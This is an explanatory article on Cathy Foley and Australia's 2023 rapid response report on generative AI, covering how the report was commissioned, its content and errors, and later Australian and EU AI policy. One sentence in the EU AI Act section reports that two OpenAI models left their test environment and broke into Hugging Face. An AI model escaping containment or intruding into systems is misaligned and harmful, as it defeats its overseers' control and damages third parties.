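# Cathy Foley and Australia's 2023 rapid response report on generative AI

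## Who is Cathy Foley, and how did the 2023 report come to be written?

Cathy Foley is an Australian physicist. From 2021 to 2024 she was Australia's Chief Scientist, the federal government's independent adviser on science and technology. She was also executive officer of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which advises the Prime Minister and other ministers on science. In early 2023 the council commissioned a short expert report on generative AI, and four university professors led the writing. The "Rapid Response Information Report: Generative AI" is dated 24 March 2023, and Foley's office released it on 1 June.

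Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. A large language model (LLM) can write because it has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A multimodal foundation model (MFM), the report's other main term, is a large general model that learns from several kinds of data, such as text and images.

The release of ChatGPT prompted the report. The American company OpenAI built the chatbot on its GPT-3.5 family of LLMs and put it online on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million users after five days. The Australian government had no agreed view of what the technology meant or who should deal with it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* (2023), a set of briefing notes from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), shows that in mid-February 2023 the department had not used ChatGPT or reviewed its cyber security.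 It had only run some small tests of AI, mainly of a simple chatbot that answered staff questions about their enterprise agreement, which sets pay and conditions. For parliamentary hearings in May, by which time the report was finished, officials prepared a reply in case a senator asked which agency was in charge: "No single agency leads AI policy issues." They also listed six agencies that had a role.

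### Foley and her office

Foley's field is physics, not AI. She took her doctorate at Macquarie University in Sydney in 1984, with a thesis on thin films of indium nitride, a semiconductor, and joined the national science agency CSIRO the following year. Her best-known work there is on SQUIDs (superconducting quantum interference devices), sensors that detect extremely weak magnetic fields and are useful for finding ore. A pulse of current in a loop of cable on the surface sets up currents in a conducting ore body below, and those currents produce a faint, fading magnetic signal that a SQUID can measure. CSIRO turned her team's sensors into a commercial system called LANDTEM, which it credits with mineral discoveries worth more than $6 billion. She became CSIRO's chief scientist in August 2018 and succeeded Alan Finkel as Australia's Chief Scientist on 1 January 2021.

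Some accounts date Foley's departure as Chief Scientist to January 2024, but the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Activity report of Australia’s Chief Scientist 2021–2024* (2025) gives 31 December 2024 and lists a speech she gave in the role that November. The government then appointed her to CSIRO's board for three years.

A Chief Scientist advises, but cannot make rules, approve or ban products, or oblige a minister to follow her advice. The office that supports her is part of the industry department. The post does bring access, and Foley served on nearly thirty committees, boards and taskforces during her term. She spent much of her time on quantum technology and new national science priorities. One of her roles, leading the "science node" of the Critical Technologies Hub, gave her a formal link to AI. The Hub, a group in the industry department, coordinated advice on technologies the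 government had marked as priorities, including AI.

The NSTC advises a higher level of government than most of these bodies. In the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Chief Scientist welcomes new members National Science and Technology Council*, Foley called it "a direct channel" from researchers to the Prime Minister and the science minister. The Prime Minister chairs the council, and the science minister is deputy chair. The other members are the Chief Scientist and the head of CSIRO, who belong because of their jobs, and six to eight appointed scientists.

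Whose report the 2023 document was depends partly on how these people divide the work. Under the Office of the Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council Terms of Reference*, a minister may ask the council for advice, and the chair or deputy chair decides whether the council takes up the request. The appointed scientists then decide how to do the work, and may commission a research report or bring in an outside partner. At least one of them sponsors each item, and they are supposed to oversee the drafting closely. The executive officer makes sure the work gets done, runs the secretariat and keeps members in contact. She can chair up to two meetings a year when both politicians are away, and she may contribute as an expert. The published terms are undated, so the rules in February 2023 may have differed in detail.

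### From Davos to publication

Foley was the first to mention such a report in public. In January 2023 she attended the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, where she spoke on panels about quantum technology, women in science, climate change and fighting bushfires. None of the panels was about AI, but she also talked about ChatGPT, and the *Australian Financial Review* published her comments on 30 January. *Chief scientist warns government to get on top of ChatGPT quickly* (van Leeuwen, 2023) opened with her warning that the government might have to step up its policymaking fast. The trade site Public Spectrum condensed the story in *Chief scientist warns government on ChatGPT* and kept her remark that she expected the government to ask her office for a report on AI and its implications.

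She also explained that for such a report, the government puts a question to her and she finds the best researchers to answer it in "1500 words flat". The government then gets the result and is told, "There you are, do what you want with it." She said a private company had released something people took up very quickly "and we haven't been ready for it". She thought the government could cope, since it already had an eSafety Commissioner and a Human Rights Commissioner's report on AI ethics to draw on. But she wanted people other than the excited developers to work out where the safeguards should go, "almost like a red team", a group that looks for what could go wrong.

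Nothing published shows whether Foley was guessing when she made the prediction, was using the press to nudge a minister, or knew that a request was coming.

During Parliament's first sitting fortnight in February 2023, the industry department sent its minister, Ed Husic, a brief marked "Urgent" that called for a "rapid response" on ChatGPT. The brief mentioned press coverage of job security and of the integrity of academic qualifications. Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023) describes the emails that show this, which journalists obtained under freedom of information law. Husic's request to the NSTC also dates from February. It is unclear which came first, so the brief may have prompted the request or simply arrived around the same time.

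Husic did not announce the request at the time. According to InnovationAus' *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan*, he disclosed it in a National Press Club speech while the work was still going on, saying he had asked the council "quietly, about a month ago". He was also the council's deputy chair, and one of the two people with authority to decide that it should take up the request.

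He said the council would consider how the technology had reached this point, how it would develop, what followed from that and "how government should respond". The writers answered two narrower questions, which are given on the official web page for Bell, Burgess and colleagues (2023), *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report*. The first was about the opportunities and risks of applying LLMs and MFMs over the next two, five and ten years. The second was about examples of strategies that other advanced economies had put in place since the launch of models like ChatGPT. Neither covered what Australia should do. Both were also hard to answer well, because the writers had only weeks to produce a ten-year forecast and less than four months of foreign policy since the launch to survey.

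The job went to the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), which brought in three of its member academies, those of science, the humanities, and technological sciences and engineering. The lead authors were Genevieve Bell of the Australian National University, Jean Burgess of Queensland University of Technology, Julian Thomas of RMIT University and Shazia Sadiq of the University of Queensland. ACOLA, whose website lists the report as Bell, Thomas and colleagues (2023), *Generative AI*, counts another 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers.

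The paper was short but involved 35 people, at least 11 of them from one research centre, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. Burgess and Thomas both held senior posts there, and the centre's announcement of the report, Dela Cruz (2023), in *Generative AI*, names nine more of its researchers among the 31 contributors and reviewers. Three of the four lead authors were fellows of the humanities academy, two were fellows of the technological sciences academy (Bell belonged to both), and ACOLA lists none of them as a fellow of the Academy of Science. The team therefore leaned towards people who study what technology does in society, and was better suited to assessing opportunities and risks than to forecasting what the models would be able to do.

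Bell had also been one of the NSTC's early expert members, named by a former science minister, according to Andrews, in *New members appointed to National Science and Technology Advisory Council*. This is not evidence that anyone steered the report, but its lead author was closer to the council than the word "commissioned" implies. The council also had few experts of its own to call on. InnovationAus' *National science council fills vacancies with three new members* reports that it lacked a full membership throughout 2023.

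Even if Husic made his request on 1 February, the writers had only a little over seven weeks to plan, draft, review and deliver the report. The council met in Canberra on 29 March, five days after the date on the report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese opened the meeting, and Husic and Foley both attended, according to the Office of the Chief Scientist's *National Science and Technology Council 15th meeting* (2023).

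The report took longer to publish than to write. The government released it on 1 June, almost ten weeks after the date on its cover. On the same day, Husic opened a public consultation with a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. The academies welcomed both documents in *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023), published by ATSE, the academy of technological sciences and engineering.

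### Who commissioned it

Readers could easily mistake the report for Foley's own. Her office published it on her website, and *Generative AI* (2023), by the law firm Cowell Clarke, introduced it as the Chief Scientist's report.

Most of the evidence suggests that the NSTC commissioned the report. Foley's office, ACOLA and the research centre all state that it did so in February 2023 at Husic's request. Their wording is nearly identical, so they probably drew on one text and should count as one source. But Husic had told the Press Club before the report came out that he had put the matter to the NSTC, and the academies said in their statement of 1 June that the government had commissioned the work through the council.

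The activity report on Foley's term makes it a little less clear who commissioned the generative AI report. In its overview, the Office of the Chief Scientist writes that she "commissioned a range of scientific reports", many of them delivered through her role as the council's executive officer, and counts the generative AI report among them. On a quick reading, this suggests that she commissioned it, but the activity report is a summary of her whole term, written afterwards by her own office. Elsewhere in it, the office more carefully describes the five published reports as the NSTC's.

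For other commissions from the same period, the Office of the Chief Scientist seems to distinguish between work it commissioned alone and work it commissioned with the council. The activity report names the office as the client for ACOLA's review of how Australia assesses its researchers. The office's *National Science and Technology Council 17th meeting* (2023) credits "the Council and the Chief Scientist" jointly for a study of careers in science and technology. The official page for the generative AI report mentions only the council, acting at the minister's request, so that is the version to rely on.

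Foley had a part in the report, but a smaller one than "commissioned" suggests. She said in January that she expected a request. As executive officer she was responsible for delivering the council's work, and her office ran the secretariat and later published the report. She may also have helped to word the two questions, suggested ACOLA or commented on drafts, all of which would have been normal in her position, but no published document shows that she did.

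The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Chief Scientist's views, so nothing in it can be taken as Foley's opinion, even where she might have agreed.

The format also limits the report. A rapid response information report is a short, peer-reviewed summary of evidence for government. It typically makes no recommendations, leaving ministers and their advisers to decide what to do. Husic had wanted to know how the government should respond, and that part of his question had to be answered elsewhere, possibly in private. According to the Office of the Chief Scientist, the council sent the government its own advice with each of its reports, but the office's list of publications from Foley's term includes no such advice on generative AI. The council may well have given ministers recommendations in 2023, but without them it is impossible to tell whether later government policy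 followed its advice.

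## What did the report say about generative AI, and how has it held up?

Much of the report explains how ChatGPT and similar systems work, which was useful because the government's central department had not yet tried the chatbot. Bell and colleagues also covered the opportunities and risks, Australia's position, and what other countries were doing. Their account of the technology and its dangers has held up fairly well, but two of their numbers were already wrong when the report came out, and they mostly declined to make the forecasts the government had asked for.

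### From a question to an answer

ChatGPT combines a model with a good deal of other software. In its summary points, ACOLA's *Rapid Response Information Report* attributes ChatGPT's appeal partly to "considerable pre- and post-processing of data".

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT in early 2023 which Australian laws protect medical records. Pre-processing software first put the question into a form the model could use, which generally means cutting the text into short pieces called tokens and adding the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions. The model then calculated which token was likely to come next, added it, and repeated the step until the answer was complete. Post-processing software could check the answer for banned content and format it as the single reply the user saw.

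In the middle step, the model produced the kind of text that tends to follow such a question. This step did not involve looking up the law, so the model could name a nonexistent Act as fluently as a real one.

Bell and colleagues used "stack" to mean all the technology a company needs to offer such a service, from supercomputers up to the interfaces that let other programs use the model. Each layer takes different skills and a lot of money, which is one reason so few companies can build the whole stack. In its summary for clients, the law firm Cowell Clarke added that regulators would have to deal with each layer separately as well as with the stack as a whole.

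The report also set out six stages at which a developer can manage risk. The first is pre-training, when the developer trains the model on a very large body of text and decides what to leave out. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often with people rating its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Filters on inputs and outputs catch some of what fine-tuning misses. Before release, testers try to make the system misbehave, much like the "red team" Foley had called for in January. At release, the developer chooses who gets access and on what terms, and afterwards it monitors how people use the product.

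The later stages matter most for Australia. An Australian regulator has little control over pre-training that an American company has already finished, but a hospital that builds a service on an American model can add its own filters, test the service on local cases and monitor it. However, a filter only hides a bias the model learned in training, and the hospital may not know what to filter for.

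### Opportunities

The report described broad areas that generative AI was expected to affect, rather than predicting particular products. In the short term, these ranged from banking and public services to education and the creative industries. Some of the examples were already in use. ACOLA mentions models that analyse medical images, bring together patient data, and evaluate and improve engineering designs, and lawyers were using the technology to analyse and draft documents. The report said that businesses would need new products and business models, as well as faster versions of what they already did, to get the full economic benefit.

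The report's most striking figure was that 19% of US jobs had at least half their tasks exposed to the technology. The figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere had released only a week before the date on the report. They counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. People and GPT-4 made those judgements from written descriptions of the tasks. The 19% therefore measures what the technology might speed up. It does not predict job losses or describe the Australian workforce.

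Bell and colleagues were fairly relaxed about employment overall. They wrote that automation "often complements human labour" and thought generative AI might create new jobs and help people make better decisions in existing ones.

### Risks

The report sorts risks into three classes. Technical risks come from the model and its data. The clearest example is hallucination, where a system states something false because those words are a likely sequence.

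Contextual and social risks concern human rights and inequality. Predictive policing illustrates these risks, although the problem starts with a technical fault. If a police force trains a system on its own records, and those records show the most crime where officers already patrolled most, the system will send officers back to the same places.

Systemic risks affect democracy or the economy as a whole. The report describes a hypothetical case in which someone uses generative AI to produce many distinct, well-written submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, which would give politicians a false picture of public opinion. It also lists market dominance by a few AI companies as a systemic risk.

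Some of this happened before many people had read the report. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon made the US stock market dip, and around the same time a US lawyer got into trouble for filing court papers that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Bell and colleagues had suggested that future systems might need to cite their sources. Citations only help if the sources are real, and when Cowell Clarke tested ChatGPT, it often cited sources that were wrong or did not exist.

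The report said developers had likely gathered large amounts of data from the internet without permission, and that this might be open to challenge under Australian privacy law. It also raised concerns about who would control Australians' health records if public services came to depend on a model trained on them. It considered keeping a person involved in each decision as a safeguard, but this does not suit every use, since some systems are useful only because they work faster than people can check.

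The report briefly mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, as a public concern that the new technology had amplified, but doesn't analyse it. That was easier to defend in March, when the report was dated, than in June, when the government released it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems two days before the report's date, too late for the writers to do much with it. But by the time the report was released, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the report gave ministers no help in deciding whether to take them seriously.

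### Australia's position

Bell and colleagues thought Australia was strong in robotics and computer vision but had little core capacity in LLMs and multimodal models. They wrote that it depended on a few mostly American companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. They also doubted whether the country had enough computing power and skilled people.

*Artificial intelligence* (Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues, 2019), a national roadmap from CSIRO's data science arm, had proposed that Australia specialise in AI for health, for cities and infrastructure, and for natural resources. There were good grounds for this, such as the driverless trucks already working in Western Australia's iron mines. General-purpose language models were not among the specialisations, so Australia entered 2023 strong in the areas it had planned for.

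The report suggested that Australia could benefit from generative AI without building a rival to GPT-4. The country has useful public datasets, and its researchers and companies could adapt foreign models to local needs. This is a sensible plan for a middle-sized country, but Australia would still depend on foreign companies, which decide what the underlying models cost and when to withdraw them.

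### What other countries were doing

Bell and colleagues wrote that, since ChatGPT's launch, the EU, Canada and China had preferred binding rules for AI, while the United States and Singapore had relied on voluntary guidance.

The comparison is useful, but it makes the binding approaches look further along than they were. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021 and the Canadian government had introduced its bill in 2022, but neither was law in March 2023. Only China had binding rules in force, including new ones on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, which took effect that January. Most of these plans were also older than ChatGPT, so they could not show how governments had reacted to it.

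The delay in publishing left the report more out of date. A week after the date on the report, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT, and it lifted the block about four weeks later. On 11 April, China published draft rules specifically for generative AI. These were exactly what Husic had asked about, and they came too late to be included but well before the report was made public.

### Two wrong numbers

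The report stated that GPT-4 "will be trained on 100 trillion parameters". Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, not the data it is trained on. The future tense is also odd, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, ten days before the date on the report. A footnote in the same report correctly said that the size of GPT-4 was unknown.

The number was an old rumour. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* traces it to a Wired article of August 2021, in which Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, said that from talking to OpenAI he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. The newsletter's author admits he helped spread the claim in an article the following month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied it soon afterwards at an online meeting, but images comparing a tiny GPT-3 with a gigantic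 GPT-4 still spread on social media after the launch of ChatGPT.

Altman denied it again in January 2023, in an interview that Futurism covered, calling the figure "complete bullshit". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the images that month. The denial was public two months before the writers finished the report. OpenAI has never published the real figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the model had more than 1 trillion parameters, which suggests that the rumoured figure was tens of times too high.

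The other mistake is Bell and colleagues' claim that 161,000 AI specialists would be needed "globally by 2030". They gave no source that explains the number, but it almost certainly comes from the CSIRO roadmap, where Hajkowicz and colleagues estimated that Australian industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 AI specialists by 2030. They had analysed more than four million Australian job advertisements, and they gave a wide range because they did not know how fast the technology would advance or how quickly businesses would adopt it. TechRepublic's *Australia Could Have 200,000 AI Tech Workers by 2030* also describes 161,000 as CSIRO's upper figure for Australia.

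The figure makes little sense as a global number. An industry estimate in the same article puts Australia's AI workforce at 33,000 in 2023, which is already a fifth of the workers the whole world would supposedly need in 2030. That estimate may use a looser definition of an AI worker than CSIRO's, but no reasonable definition would explain the difference.

The error is more surprising because one of the roadmap's peer reviewers worked at ACOLA. It also weakened the report's case that Australia was short of skills, because it turned a high estimate of Australia's needs into a very low estimate of the world's.

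Neither number affects the main findings, and seven weeks is not long to check everything. But the report was a peer-reviewed paper for ministers, and people repeated its claims. Cowell Clarke told its clients as fact that "ChatGPT-4" had 100 trillion parameters, then wrongly explained in a footnote that parameters are controls such as "temperature", which sets how random the answers are. On the day the report was released, the opposition welcomed it in the Coalition's *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023) and asked people to keep the technology's benefits in mind as well as its risks. Neither the official page nor ACOLA's has a correction notice.

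### How its expectations have turned out

The government had asked about the next two, five and ten years. Bell and colleagues replied that it was "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade", citing the speed of innovation, the scale of investment and the lack of technical information, and they gave no separate forecast for any of the three periods. They were surely right about ten years, but asking about two years was more reasonable. Even a rough set of scenarios with probabilities would have helped ministers plan and let later readers score the predictions. Without one, readers can check only the report's looser expectations.

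In March 2023 the EU's institutions had not settled whether the AI Act would cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4. The Commission's original draft concentrated on particular high-risk uses and had no rules for such models, but the final Act covers them. Their providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

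The Commission has started to use these powers. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The 2023 report complained that developers disclosed too little about their models, and the Commission's legal right to request information is the most direct remedy so far. This remedy has limits. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

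That complaint appears in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, which also reports delays to the rest of the Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2028. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission their contact point for enforcement. The rules for general-purpose models, which were missing from the first draft, are now further along than the rules the Act began with.

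Canada's bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. Read as a guide to where binding rules were coming, the report's comparison was right about the EU and China but wrong about Canada. China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. In the US, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models in October 2023 to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Singapore kept to its voluntary approach and published a framework for generative AI in 2024.

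**Jobs.** Evidence from 2025 partly supports the report. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. But the records end in 2024, when the tools were much weaker. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll data and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were much larger where people used AI to replace tasks than where they used it to help with them. So "often complements" was a fair summary for experienced workers, but it left out the possibility that beginners might fare worse.

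The report noted that a small number of organisations and countries, notably the United States and China, did most of the work on generative AI. CSIRO's count a year later supported this finding. Of at least 125 foundation models worldwide, 73% came from the United States and 15% from China, according to GovTech Review's *CSIRO report maps sovereign capability to build 'foundational' AI tech* (2024). Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted only notable models released in 2024, and listed 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe.

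A country can now do more without building its own model than it could when the report was written. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, run on their own computers and modify. That makes the local adaptation Bell and colleagues had in mind much easier, and an Australian university that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the supplier changes its terms. The university still needs the computing power to run the model, and it still depends on developers in China or the United States to release the next one.

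## What did the Australian government do after the report?

In 2023 and 2024 the government moved towards binding rules for the riskiest uses of AI. In December 2025 it dropped the idea and chose to rely mainly on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to watch for gaps. People who had worked on the 2023 report helped at several points, but it is much harder to show that the report itself changed a decision.

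### The consultation

On 1 June 2023, the day the report came out, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023). Husic announced both documents in the department's media release, *Safe and responsible AI*. The discussion paper covered existing rules, possible gaps and options for filling them. The report was meant to provide "a scientific basis for discussions about the way forward".

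The department asked the public 20 questions and offered a draft method for managing risk, according to *An AI balancing act*, a summary from the law firm MinterEllison (Mellis and Thomas, 2023). The draft had three levels of risk, and developers and users of AI would have more duties at each higher level. The department defined high risk as effects that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. It also asked whether Australia should ban some uses outright, whether government agencies needed different rules from companies, and how to treat foundation models.

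The definition of high risk had a weakness, because some harms that look reversible are not. A government that wrongly cuts off someone's welfare payments can restore them later, but the person may have lost their home in the meantime because they couldn't pay the rent. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023), writing for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, used this case in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* to argue that three risk levels might be too few.

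The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had planned to close the consultation on 26 July but kept it open until 4 August. It received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, according to its *Published responses*. Another 345 people attended a virtual town hall, and more than 200 went to roundtables.

Almost everyone who wrote in wanted the government to act on the harms of AI, and most agreed that voluntary promises from companies would not be enough. They disagreed about whether Australia needed new laws or improvements to its existing ones.

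### Towards binding rules

The government replied on 17 January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It concluded that existing laws probably did too little to prevent harm, and that the worst gaps concerned high-risk uses and the most advanced general-purpose models. It promised to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, while leaving low-risk uses "largely unimpeded".

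The government had committed only to considering rules, and had not yet decided whether to put them in existing laws or a new AI Act. Husic's accompanying release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, listed immediate steps that included a voluntary safety standard, work on voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and an expert group to develop options for the mandatory guardrails.

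The group of twelve first met on 2 February 2024, and its term ended on 30 June. Its members included lawyers, computer scientists and AI ethics specialists. They advised the department on testing, transparency and accountability, the three subjects the government had chosen for possible regulation.

In September 2024 the government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and, alongside it, a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails. Suppose a company sold software that ranked job applicants, a use that would probably have counted as high-risk. Under the proposal, it would have had to:

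- put someone in charge of compliance and manage the risks
- check its data, test the software and keep monitoring it after release
- make sure a person could step in
- tell applicants about the AI and give them a way to challenge the result
- share information with other businesses in the supply chain and keep records
- show, through a formal assessment, that it had done all this

The voluntary standard had nearly the same ten items as the mandatory version. The main difference was the last item, under which companies were to consult the people their systems affected instead of proving that they complied. Companies could ignore the standard, but those that followed it would do most of what the mandatory version required.

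The government also proposed applying the mandatory guardrails to general-purpose models regardless of their use, since developers can't foresee every way customers will use them. It listed three ways to legislate the guardrails: change existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would amend them together, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. Information Age's *Australian govt proposes EU-style AI regulations* reported that bans on some dangerous systems were also possible.

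The proposals paper had the same main title as the 2023 discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, but the government was now much surer about the problem. It wrote that the current regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The consultation on the proposals paper drew more than 300 submissions. In November, a Senate committee that had been studying AI recommended the strongest option, a dedicated law covering high-risk uses across the economy.

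### New laws or existing ones?

Most of the technology companies that responded in 2023 told the government that updating current laws would work better than writing new ones for AI, according to remarks by Husic quoted in *ADM+S acknowledged for contribution to Commonwealth Governments' discussion paper* (Nickels, 2023). The companies were right that existing law already covered a lot. The Privacy Act applies to personal information that a company uses to build an AI system, consumer law applies to AI products, and medical device rules apply to software that diagnoses patients. The regulator for medical devices also knows more about hospitals than a new AI regulator would.

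Another worry was that detailed rules would suit the AI systems of the day but work badly as the technology changed, so some submissions asked for rules about outcomes, whatever technology produced them. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent adviser on economic policy, urged the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The commission thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort, partly because it feared that heavy regulation would reduce Australia's economic gains from AI.

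Consumer groups, human rights groups and many academics wanted new laws. They argued mainly that courts usually deal with harm after it has happened, often one person at a time, whereas an AI system can harm thousands of people before anyone gets a hearing. Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) argued in *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* that developers should therefore have to reduce risks during design and keep checking for them after release.

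They also doubted that Australia's existing laws were adequate. Regulators overseas had often acted against AI companies by enforcing consumer and privacy rights that Australians did not have, and attempts to add those rights had been "extremely slow". Australia's consumer guarantees seemed likely to cover the company that sells an app but not the company that made the model inside it. So if a hundred Australian apps used the same faulty model, the law might apply to the small businesses selling them but not to the one developer that could fix the fault.

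But new rules for AI would not solve this on their own. In their 2023 submission, Weatherall and colleagues supported a risk-based system only with reservations, because asking a company to reduce its risks achieves little if it can refuse without consequences. They wanted clear liability and regulators with enough resources to enforce it, which means fixing existing law too.

Relying on existing laws makes most sense where a regulator already knows the field and can act before a product reaches the public, as with medical devices. It is weakest for general-purpose models, because no single regulator covers all their uses and most of their developers are overseas. It also depends on the government fixing those laws, which it had been slow to do even before ChatGPT.

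### The National AI Plan and 2026

Husic left the portfolio in May 2025, before the government made its choice. His successor in charge of industry policy, Tim Ayres, released the National AI Plan that December. The plan did not go ahead with the ten mandatory guardrails. It kept existing laws as the foundation and left existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields, a system the government had called unfit for AI's distinct risks about fifteen months earlier.

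The plan still included some binding measures. Its section on risks, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, refers to enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act and criminal penalties for sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The government was also considering restrictions on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and changes to deal with biased algorithms. It ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, so AI companies would not get a general right to copy Australian works for training without permission.

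These measures address known harms and may work well for those. But unlike the 2024 proposal, they would not require developers to test general-purpose models for unknown dangers before releasing them in Australia.

In November 2025, the government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute, with $29.9 million in funding and a planned opening in early 2026. Its role was to test advanced systems, share what it learned with institutes in other countries, and tell ministers and regulators where the law fell short. It could not order a company to change or withdraw a model. A regulator with the right powers could act on its findings, but it might not be clear which regulator had those powers over a general-purpose model.

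The Prime Minister announced Australian standards for AI in July 2026. Standards can be voluntary or legally binding, so the term alone does not show whether the government had moved back towards mandatory rules. A parliamentary joint committee on AI held hearings in October. In November, Science & Technology Australia, which represents the country's scientists and technologists, called for the mandatory guardrails that the government had proposed more than two years earlier.

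### How much did the report matter?

There is good evidence that the government used the report. The industry department had almost ten weeks between the date on the report and the release of its own discussion paper, and both Nickels and HSF Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023) described the discussion paper as building on the report. Their wording is similar, so they may both have been repeating the government's description, which does not show which ideas the department took.

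According to Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response*, the government's interim response cited the report when discussing the opportunities of AI. That part of the response mentions systems that analyse medical images and improve engineering designs, two examples that also appear in ACOLA's summary of the report. This is real but slight evidence of the report's influence, as the government could easily have learned elsewhere that AI can help doctors read scans.

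The report may have had more effect on how officials described the risks. Bell and colleagues had divided the risks into technical, contextual and social, and systemic. The government's interim response also listed technical, contextual and systemic risks, and added categories for opaque systems and unforeseen dangers. Officials could have taken these categories from the report, but the government presented them as a way of sorting the submissions it received, some of which probably came from people who had read the report.

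Some of the report's experts also kept advising the government. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists twelve members, four of whom had contributed to or reviewed the report: Ed Santow, Nicolas Suzor, Toby Walsh and Kimberlee Weatherall. Weatherall had also led the research centre's 2023 submission, to which two of the report's lead authors, Jean Burgess and Julian Thomas, contributed. The government's interim response included a diagram, based on that submission, of the harms that can occur at each stage of an AI system's life. Husic had praised the submission for listing laws that needed updating, from privacy to political advertising.

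The people who worked on the report had a clearer influence than the report itself, though the report may not be why they were in the group. Australia has a fairly small pool of AI policy specialists, and Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Walsh, one of the country's best-known AI researchers, were likely choices for any such group. Foley was not a member, although Bronwyn Fox, who held the separate post of CSIRO's chief scientist, was.

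The organisations that took part also had some reason to stress their influence. When the interim response came out, the Australian Academy of Science noted its own advice to the NSTC in *Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024) and welcomed that the government had "built on the advice of the research sector". The academy was right that the government had drawn on researchers, but many of them had also advised it through the public consultation.

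There is no public evidence that the report led the government to propose mandatory guardrails. The report made no recommendations, and by January 2024 officials had other reasons to consider binding rules. They had received hundreds of submissions, many asking for new laws. Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, in November 2023, and the EU had reached a deal on its AI Act the following month.

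Ministers had the same report when they proposed mandatory guardrails in 2024 and when they dropped them in 2025, which makes it even harder to link the report to government policy. The report described what might go wrong, which mattered for both decisions, but left open how much regulation Australia should accept to prevent it.

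## What has Foley herself said about AI?

Foley has described AI as a useful technology whose benefits depend on public trust. In her published remarks she called for transparency, accountability, privacy and diversity, and in 2022 she said regulation would be needed, but she never set out what a law should contain. Most of her remarks come from two speeches, one a year before ChatGPT's release and the other ten months after it. The 2023 report does not count as a statement of her views, because its disclaimer separates its findings from them.

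### The 2021 oration

Foley gave the longer of the two speeches, the Ninian Stephen Law Program Oration, at the University of Melbourne on 21 October 2021. She spoke by video from her home in Sydney. According to the Office of the Chief Scientist, the talk launched a programme on emerging technologies at the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics.

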